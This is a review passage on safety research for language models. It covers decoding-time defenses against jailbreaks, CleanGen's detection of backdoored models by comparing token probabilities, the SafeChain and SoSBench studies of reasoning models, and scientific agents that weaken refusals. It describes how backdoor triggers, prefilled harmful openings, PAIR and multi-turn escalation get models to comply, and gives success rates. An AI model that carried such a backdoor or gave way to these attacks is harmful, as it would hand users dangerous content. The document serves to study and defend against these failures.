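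*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) raises the same concern about decoding-time defenses in general, which often intervene when the original answer would have been safe.

### Smaller experts and longer protection

SecDecoding avoids fine-tuning the large model. Wang, Liu and colleagues take a small model of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tune a copy for safety, and measure how far the copy's scores differ from those of the small original. They add this difference to the large model's scores before softmax, so negative values cause no problem:

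z_new = z_large + α_t (z_expert − z_base)

The weight α_t changes at every token. It is close to zero when the two small models agree about refusal words, as they usually do on harmless requests, and it shrinks gradually as the answer gets longer. The training data also includes 18 harmless questions with normal answers, whereas SafeDecoding's expert was trained only on refusals.

In tests by Wang, Liu and colleagues, SecDecoding lowered the average ASR to 8% on the large Qwen2 model and 12% on Llama 3 70B. On Llama 3 8B, it matched SafeDecoding's 3% and kept the helpfulness rating at 4.07. They acknowledge that the method depends on whether the small models can recognize an attack.

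*Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* deals more directly with attacks that supply the start of the model's answer. Wang, Zhu and Cheng trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model to stop partway through harmful answers and had it draft tokens for the large model to check. If most of the drafts pass the check against the large model's combined distribution, the program treats the request as harmless and mostly follows the large model. If many fail, the program also admits tokens that only the small model ranks highly. SafeDecoding cannot admit these tokens because it keeps only those that both of its models rank highly.

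The method checks the answer throughout generation, so it can act even after a harmful opening. When the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer were supplied, the ASR fell to 5.8% on Llama 2 7B and 10.3% on Vicuna. On XSTest, the judge model classified 20.8% of responses as wrongful refusals, barely more than without a defense. The drafts also made generation 8% to 29% faster per token. The main drawback was in mathematics, where Llama 2 13B's score fell from 32.3 to 26.5, probably because the small model is poor at math.

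### CleanGen and backdoors

CleanGen applies the comparison of two models to a different threat. Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model usually can't inspect its training data, which an attacker may have poisoned. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen*, observe that when the trigger appears, a backdoored model gives the attacker's chosen text much higher probabilities than an unaffected model would. Their defense gives each token a suspicion score:

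s = p_target(x) / p_reference(x)

The target is the model that may have a backdoor, and the reference is a second, usually weaker model with the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. CleanGen divides the target's probability for a token by the reference's, and if this ratio, s, reaches 20, it replaces the token with one from the reference. For example, it would replace a token with a probability of 0.90 in the target and 0.03 in the reference, a ratio of 30, but keep one with 0.90 and 0.30, a ratio of 3. Since no probability exceeds 1, CleanGen can only replace tokens that have a probability of at most 5% in the reference. An attacker's text could get through if its tokens also had fairly high probabilities in the reference.

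Li and colleagues tested five backdoors on 7-billion-parameter models. ASR here means the share of responses containing what the attacker wanted.

| Backdoor's effect | ASR without defense | ASR with CleanGen | MT-Bench, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted opinions | 35% | 2% | 5.08, 5.11 |
| Inserted code | 45% | 0% | 5.02, 5.14 |
| Favoring a brand | 20% | 0% | 6.10, 6.09 |
| Harmful content, several turns | 65% | 2% | 6.31, 6.30 |
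| Harmful content, single turn | 77% | 3% | 5.81, 5.77 |

The strongest alternative to CleanGen overall removed some of the model's weights and then fine-tuned it. It kept the attack success rate (ASR) at 12% or less but lowered MT-Bench scores by 0.86 to 2.34 points. CleanGen's results changed little when Li and colleagues varied its threshold from 5 to 50.

CleanGen increased the time per token by 30% on average. To limit the delay, the target writes k tokens before the reference checks them all in one pass. A larger k means fewer checks but wastes more work when CleanGen rejects an early token and has to discard everything after it. If each token has the same independent chance q of rejection, and a pass through either model takes equally long, the ratio of the time with CleanGen to the time without it is:

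(k + 1)q / [1 − (1 − q)ᵏ]

With the measured q of 0.089, the ratio is lowest at k = 4, at about 1.43. In the experiments, k = 4 was also fastest on average, with a ratio of 1.30.

SafeDecoding and CleanGen use their second models in nearly opposite ways. SafeDecoding's expert model closely resembles the original but is more likely to refuse, and the method triples small differences between the two for two tokens. CleanGen's reference model only needs to be free of the original's backdoor, even if it is no safer in general, and the method ignores any difference below twentyfold. This high threshold probably helps explain why CleanGen reduces helpfulness so little, since it replaced fewer than 5% of tokens when no trigger was present.

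The defense relies on the assumption that the same attacker has not compromised both models. When Li and colleagues tested reference models with a different backdoor from the target's, the attack success rate stayed at 5% or below. If both models had the same backdoor, both would assign the attacker's text a high probability, the ratio would stay low, and CleanGen would let the text through. This could happen without a deliberate attack on the reference model if its developers fine-tuned it on the same poisoned public dataset.

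## Safety in reasoning models and in scientific questions

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before its final answer, so harmful material can appear far beyond the opening tokens that SafeDecoding controls. It can also appear in the reasoning when the answer is a refusal. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether long reasoning makes models safer and introduces a safety training set for reasoning models. SoSBench, a benchmark from the same year, tests models on harmful requests that take scientific knowledge to recognize.

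### Judging the reasoning as well as the answer

Jiang and colleagues compared the verdicts of five existing judges with human labels, because nobody knew how well such judges handled long reasoning. Six reasoning models answered 60 requests from StrongReject, a set of requests that violate developers' usage policies. The researchers labeled the 360 responses by hand and dropped those they were unsure about, which left 272.

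Checking responses for a list of refusal phrases matched the human labels 70.2% of the time. That is a poor result, since labeling every response safe would have scored about 53%. Llama Guard did best at 88.2%, eight responses ahead of StrongReject's own judge at 85.3%. Its accuracy would probably have been lower on the full set, because the researchers had removed the quarter of responses that people found hardest to classify.

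Jiang and colleagues then used Llama Guard to score the reasoning and answer together. They sampled K = 5 responses to each request and gave each response a value s, which is 1 if it is safe and 0 if not:

Safe@1 = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K

Safe@K = 1 if every s is 1, and 0 otherwise

Safe@1 is the share of responses that are safe, and Safe@K is the share of requests for which all K responses are safe. Safe@K matters more when an attacker can repeat a request. R1-7B, a small reasoning model, had a Safe@1 of 35.3% and a Safe@K of 15.0%. If every response had the same independent 35.3% chance of being safe, Safe@K would be only about 0.5%, so the model must have been reliably safe on some requests and usually unsafe on others.

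### Results for the DeepSeek-R1 family

DeepSeek-R1 is an open-weight reasoning model from early 2025. Its developer also fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models to reason in the same way. The table gives Safe@1 with greedy decoding (one response per request) on StrongReject's 310 requests and on 250 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks based on tactics that real users tried. The Safe@K results use the smaller set of 60 StrongReject requests.

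| Model | StrongReject, Safe@1 | StrongReject, Safe@K | WildJailbreak, Safe@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | 19.2% | 11.7% | 48.8% |
| R1-7B | 36.4% | 15.0% | 49.6% |
| R1-8B | 46.6% | 18.3% | 48.8% |
| R1-14B | 42.8% | 26.7% | 54.8% |
| R1-32B | 50.5% | 31.7% | 57.2% |
| R1-70B | 55.3% | 33.3% | 67.2% |
| R1 (671B) | 84.7% | 78.3% | 62.8% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that safety improves with size within a model family. The trend exists, with exceptions, but these models differ in more than size. DeepSeek made R1-70B from a Llama model that already had safety training and R1-7B from a Qwen model specialized in mathematics.

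*SafeChain* also states that no model was strongly safe on both test sets. That was true of the 12 models in the first preprint, but the final version added Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose responses were safe 100% of the time on the smaller StrongReject set and 99.2% of the time on WildJailbreak. A model that reasons at length can evidently still score well, although filters outside the model may have contributed to Claude's scores.

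Jiang and colleagues compared R1-70B with the Llama 3.3 model it was fine-tuned from to see how training on long reasoning affects safety. On 350 pairs of responses, GPT-4o judged the Llama model safer in 45.7% of cases and R1-70B safer in 32.3%, with the rest tied. This agrees with Li and colleagues, who found a larger loss of safety after similar fine-tuning of Llama 3.1.

### Unsafe reasoning before a safe answer

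For the R1 models, Jiang and colleagues also had Llama Guard judge the reasoning and the answer separately.

| Reasoning, answer | StrongReject | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, safe | 41.1% | 49.0% |
| Safe, unsafe | 1.7% | 6.5% |
| Unsafe, safe | 22.4% | 8.1% |
| Unsafe, unsafe | 34.8% | 36.5% |

On StrongReject, 63.5% of the responses had safe final answers, but only 41.1% were also safe in their reasoning. This difference matters more for DeepSeek-R1, which shows its reasoning to users, than for OpenAI's o-series models, which don't. A DeepSeek-R1 user can read the harmful reasoning and ignore the refusal.

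Responses with unsafe reasoning were also more likely to end in an unsafe answer. On StrongReject, 61% of them did, compared with 4% of responses with safe reasoning. The unsafe reasoning may have led to the unsafe answers, but these figures can't establish that, because the model's failure to recognize a request as harmful could cause both.

### Making a model think less or more

A better test is to change the reasoning and see how this affects the answer. Jiang and colleagues did this in three ways, without any training. ZeroThink starts the model's reply with an empty reasoning section, so the model answers directly. LessThink supplies one prewritten sentence of reasoning, to the effect that the request needs little thought. MoreThink keeps the model reasoning until it has tried to stop ten times or written 10,000 tokens.

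| Safe@1, greedy decoding | Normal | ZeroThink | LessThink | MoreThink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B, StrongReject | 36.4% | 99.7% | 94.2% | 42.2% |
| R1-7B, WildJailbreak | 49.6% | 89.2% | 64.0% | 52.0% |
| R1-70B, StrongReject | 55.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 86.9% |
| R1-70B, WildJailbreak | 67.2% | 98.8% | 94.8% | 73.6% |

Part of ZeroThink's advantage comes from how safety is measured, because with no reasoning, Llama Guard evaluates only the answer. But ZeroThink must have made the answers safer too, since only 63.5% of the R1 family's normal answers to StrongReject were safe when judged alone. Jiang and colleagues infer that the models have a strong safety instinct that their reasoning can override. Xu and colleagues drew a similar inference from the refusal words that still ranked highly during a jailbreak.

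ZeroThink removes the reasoning, which is the purpose of such a model. The paper gives no math, coding or over-refusal scores for ZeroThink, so the size of the loss is unknown. ZeroThink also relies on the same weakness that ChatBug exploits and, as with SafeDecoding, anyone running an open model can leave it out. MoreThink keeps the reasoning but needs much more computation, and it improved R1-7B's safety very little.

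### Safety training with reasoning included

The SafeChain dataset is meant to make a model safer while it continues to reason. Jiang and colleagues took 50,000 requests from WildJailbreak, divided equally among plain harmful requests, harmful requests written as jailbreaks, and harmless versions of each. They had R1-70B answer each request five times, with its reasoning included, and kept one response at random if Llama Guard classified all five as safe. The resulting dataset has 40,000 examples, 45% of them harmful requests, and cost about $200 to produce.

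The filter kept 88% of the harmless requests but only 69% of the plain harmful ones, so the training set leaves out many of the requests that R1-70B, the teacher model, handled unreliably.

For comparison, the researchers paired the same 40,000 requests with ordinary safe responses from GPT-3.5, which have no long reasoning and are about a quarter as long. They fine-tuned R1-7B and R1-8B on each dataset. The results for R1-7B were:

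| Test of R1-7B | Before | Ordinary data | SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject, safe | 36.4% | 95.2% | 53.4% |
| WildJailbreak, safe | 49.6% | 96.8% | 61.2% |
| XSTest, harmless requests refused | 3.2% | 8.4% | 4.4% |
| GSM8K, school math | 81.0% | 75.7% | 79.5% |
| MATH-500, harder math | 83.4% | 79.4% | 83.6% |
| AIME 2024, competition math | 40.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| HumanEval, coding | 39.0% | 62.2% | 63.4% |
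| LiveCodeBench, harder coding | 39.3% | 14.5% | 39.6% |

Training on ordinary data made the model far safer but much worse at hard programming problems. It probably taught the model to answer without reasoning, as it does under ZeroThink, which would explain both effects. Training on SafeChain avoided the loss on LiveCodeBench, but nearly half of the model's responses to StrongReject were still unsafe.

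SafeChain did little damage to math and coding ability, and much less than the ordinary data did, but Jiang and colleagues overstate this when they say it preserved ability on all benchmarks. R1-8B fell from 86.6% to 83.2% on MATH-500. R1-7B's AIME score fell from 40.0% to 33.3%, a loss of only two of the 30 problems. R1-8B went from 5 problems to 13 on the same test, so AIME is too erratic here to show either a loss or a gain. They also suggest that training on reasoning may even improve ability, but the gain on HumanEval doesn't support this, because the ordinary data produced almost the same gain.

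The safety gains also need to be checked by an independent judge, because Llama Guard both selected the training examples and scored the trained models. A model could therefore score higher by learning to write whatever Llama Guard approves, including responses it approves by mistake. Replacing a fifth of R1-70B's responses with ones from R1-7B, which takes less compute to run, cut the StrongReject score after training from 53.4% to 43.8%. That removed more than half of the improvement, although Jiang and colleagues describe the improvement as maintained.

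In the lab's earlier Magpie paper (2024), Xu and colleagues had an aligned chat model generate requests as well as answers. They gave the model only the part of the chat template that comes before a user's message. Because a language model continues whatever text it receives, it wrote a plausible user question, which the researchers then gave back to it to answer. Repeating this produces a large training set without human-written questions. The generated questions mostly resemble everyday requests, so they are better suited to teaching helpfulness than refusal, and developers who want safety data still have to add harmful requests, as SafeChain does. A later study by Xu and colleagues, listed on the *Luyao Niu* page, used twenty models as teachers for five base models and found that larger or stronger models were not necessarily better at teaching instruction following.

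### How SoSBench selects its questions

Requests in tests such as AdvBench mostly describe the harm in everyday words. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) designed *SoSBench* to contain requests whose danger an expert would recognize but a general reader might miss. It has 3,000 requests, 500 each in biology, chemistry, medicine, pharmacology, physics and psychology.

The researchers began with hazards named in laws, regulations and international standards. In chemistry, for example, they took substances with the highest ratings for both flammability and instability in a fire safety standard. They added technical names from scientific databases and put the terms into request templates, some from AdvBench and some they wrote themselves. GPT-4o-mini then rewrote the requests to make them more varied.

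After each rewrite, three small models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B) answered the new request, and Llama Guard 3 counted the harmful answers. The program kept rewriting requests about a hazard until one had drawn harmful answers from all three models. When choosing which request to rewrite next, it weighted each by one plus its number of harmful answers, so a request with two was three times as likely to be chosen as a request with none. The researchers sampled the final set from the resulting pool and inspected it by hand.

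This screening makes it hard to treat the results as a general rate of harm. It favors requests that get past weak safety training, which probably raises the scores of most models, especially those that share weaknesses with the three screeners. Jiang and colleagues argue that a stronger model would refuse the discarded requests or lack the knowledge to answer them. But the small models may have failed to answer some of those requests only because they didn't know enough. A more capable model might answer them, so the screening could also hide dangers specific to stronger models. Testing models on unscreened requests would help separate these effects. Comparisons between models on the final set are still useful because all the models receive the same requests.

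The ICLR 2026 version of *SoSBench* classifies 41% of its requests as illicit behavior, 26% as unlicensed advice and high-risk decisions, 15% as misinformation, 12% as promoting self-harm, and only 4% as violence and terrorism.

### What 26 models did

The main measure is the policy violation rate, the share of responses that GPT-5 judges to break a detailed usage policy. GPT-5 is instructed to count any direct compliance as a violation, even if the answer is only partly correct, so the rate reflects how often models comply more than how dangerous their answers are in practice. GPT-5 agreed with human labels 85.2% of the time, and Llama Guard agreed 84.9% of the time.

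DeepSeek-R1 had a rate of 84.9%, GPT-4.1 50.3% and GPT-5 20.4%. Across all 26 models, the rates ranged from 10.6% for Claude 4 Sonnet with thinking turned on to 87.8% for the 70-billion-parameter R1 model. Most models did worst in pharmacology, where GPT-5's rate was 41.8%, compared with 10.4% in physics. Jiang and colleagues point out that earlier safety tests covered pharmacology less, so developers may have left it out of their training too.

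The measured rates depend on which model is the judge. The paper's conclusion still gives DeepSeek-R1's rate as 79.1%, a figure from an earlier version that used GPT-4.1 as the judge. GPT-4.1 is also the default judge in *SOS BENCH*, the version of the test in Inspect Evals, the UK government's public collection of evaluations. Inspect Evals results are comparable with the paper's only if both use the same judge.

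Larger models were often safer, but not always. The violation rate of the R1 models built on Qwen and Llama fell steadily from 94.8% at 1.5 billion parameters to 87.8% at 70 billion, while Gemma 3 hardly improved and got slightly worse at its largest size. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models gain both knowledge and safety as they grow, and that the violation rate rises when knowledge grows faster than safety. This fits the results, but they did not measure knowledge and safety separately. Extra scientific training didn't make models safer. Six models specialized in science had violation rates between 59.3% and 91.5%.

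These rates are for plain requests. On a 300-question subset, three simple jailbreaks raised Llama 4 Maverick's rate from 28% to at least 80%. An attack that escalates over several turns raised the rate above 92% for all four models tested, including o4-mini, which started at 25%.

### When reasoning makes a model safer

SoSBench provides some of the best evidence in the lab's work that reasoning can improve safety. All three Claude models tested with thinking on and off had lower violation rates with it on.

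| Model | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 17.7% | 14.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 23.7% | 10.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.7% | 14.1% |

The judge read the visible reasoning as well as the answer, which should have made responses with thinking look less safe. Responses without thinking were also limited to 512 tokens, a tenth of the limit with thinking, which left less room for harmful detail. The improvement with thinking is therefore unlikely to result from how the researchers measured it. DeepSeek's models show the opposite pattern, with 79.8% for the ordinary model V3 and 84.9% for R1, though these two differ in more than their reasoning.

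Jiang and colleagues also tested the effect of increasing the amount of reasoning, as distinct from turning it on. With more reasoning, violations rose in the two models that show their reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 mini, and fell slightly in the two that hide it, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They conclude that longer visible reasoning gives harmful content more chances to appear, while the final answers become only slightly safer. The test covered only two models of each kind, but the result fits SafeChain's distinction between reasoning and answers.

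What a model learns to reason about probably matters more than how long it reasons. Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs*, train models to reason over safety policies before responding, aiming to reduce both jailbreaks and needless refusals. SafeChain, by contrast, only selects reasoning that happens to be safe. Lu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Really Reduce Harmfulness from Jailbreaking?*, note that recent reasoning models resist most jailbreaks, but they find in a theoretical analysis that reasoning can both reduce and increase harmfulness.

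Evidence from 2026 is also mixed. In *ForesightSafety Bench*, Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on a wide range of risks, including those in scientific research. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version tuned for long reasoning, was less safe than the standard V3.2 on several measures. The researchers take this as evidence for a trade-off between reasoning and safety, but the Claude results show that the trade-off isn't inevitable.

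### Later science tests and AI agents

SoSBench has no matching set of harmless science questions, so a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything. In *SafeSci*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models and found both serious weaknesses and excessive refusal on safety-related questions. SoSBench also treats every violation as equal. *SciHazard* (2026), which also has 3,000 questions but covers twelve disciplines, scores separate components of harm instead.

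SoSBench covers 26 models, all from before 2026, tested without search or other tools. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) tested newer models both alone and inside five scientific agents, which are programs that give a model instructions, tools and several steps to complete a task. The study used 50 harmful chemistry requests from SafeSci's benchmark and counted an attack as successful if any of three attempts produced a harmful response.

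Without an agent, GPT-5.2 complied with one of the 50 direct requests (2%). Inside three of the five agents, it complied with 20%, 24% and 72%, while the other two made little difference. None of the agents raised GPT-6-Luna's compliance rate for direct requests. But PAIR, the attack that repeatedly revises its prompt, succeeded on 2% of requests against GPT-6-Luna alone and on 8% to 30% inside the agents.

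These rates can't be compared with SoSBench's because the requests and judges differ. Lee and colleagues used GPT-5.5 for all the judging, and no chemists checked whether the answers would work. They don't yet know which part of an agent weakens refusals. The instructions, the tools and the repeated calls to the model are all possible causes.
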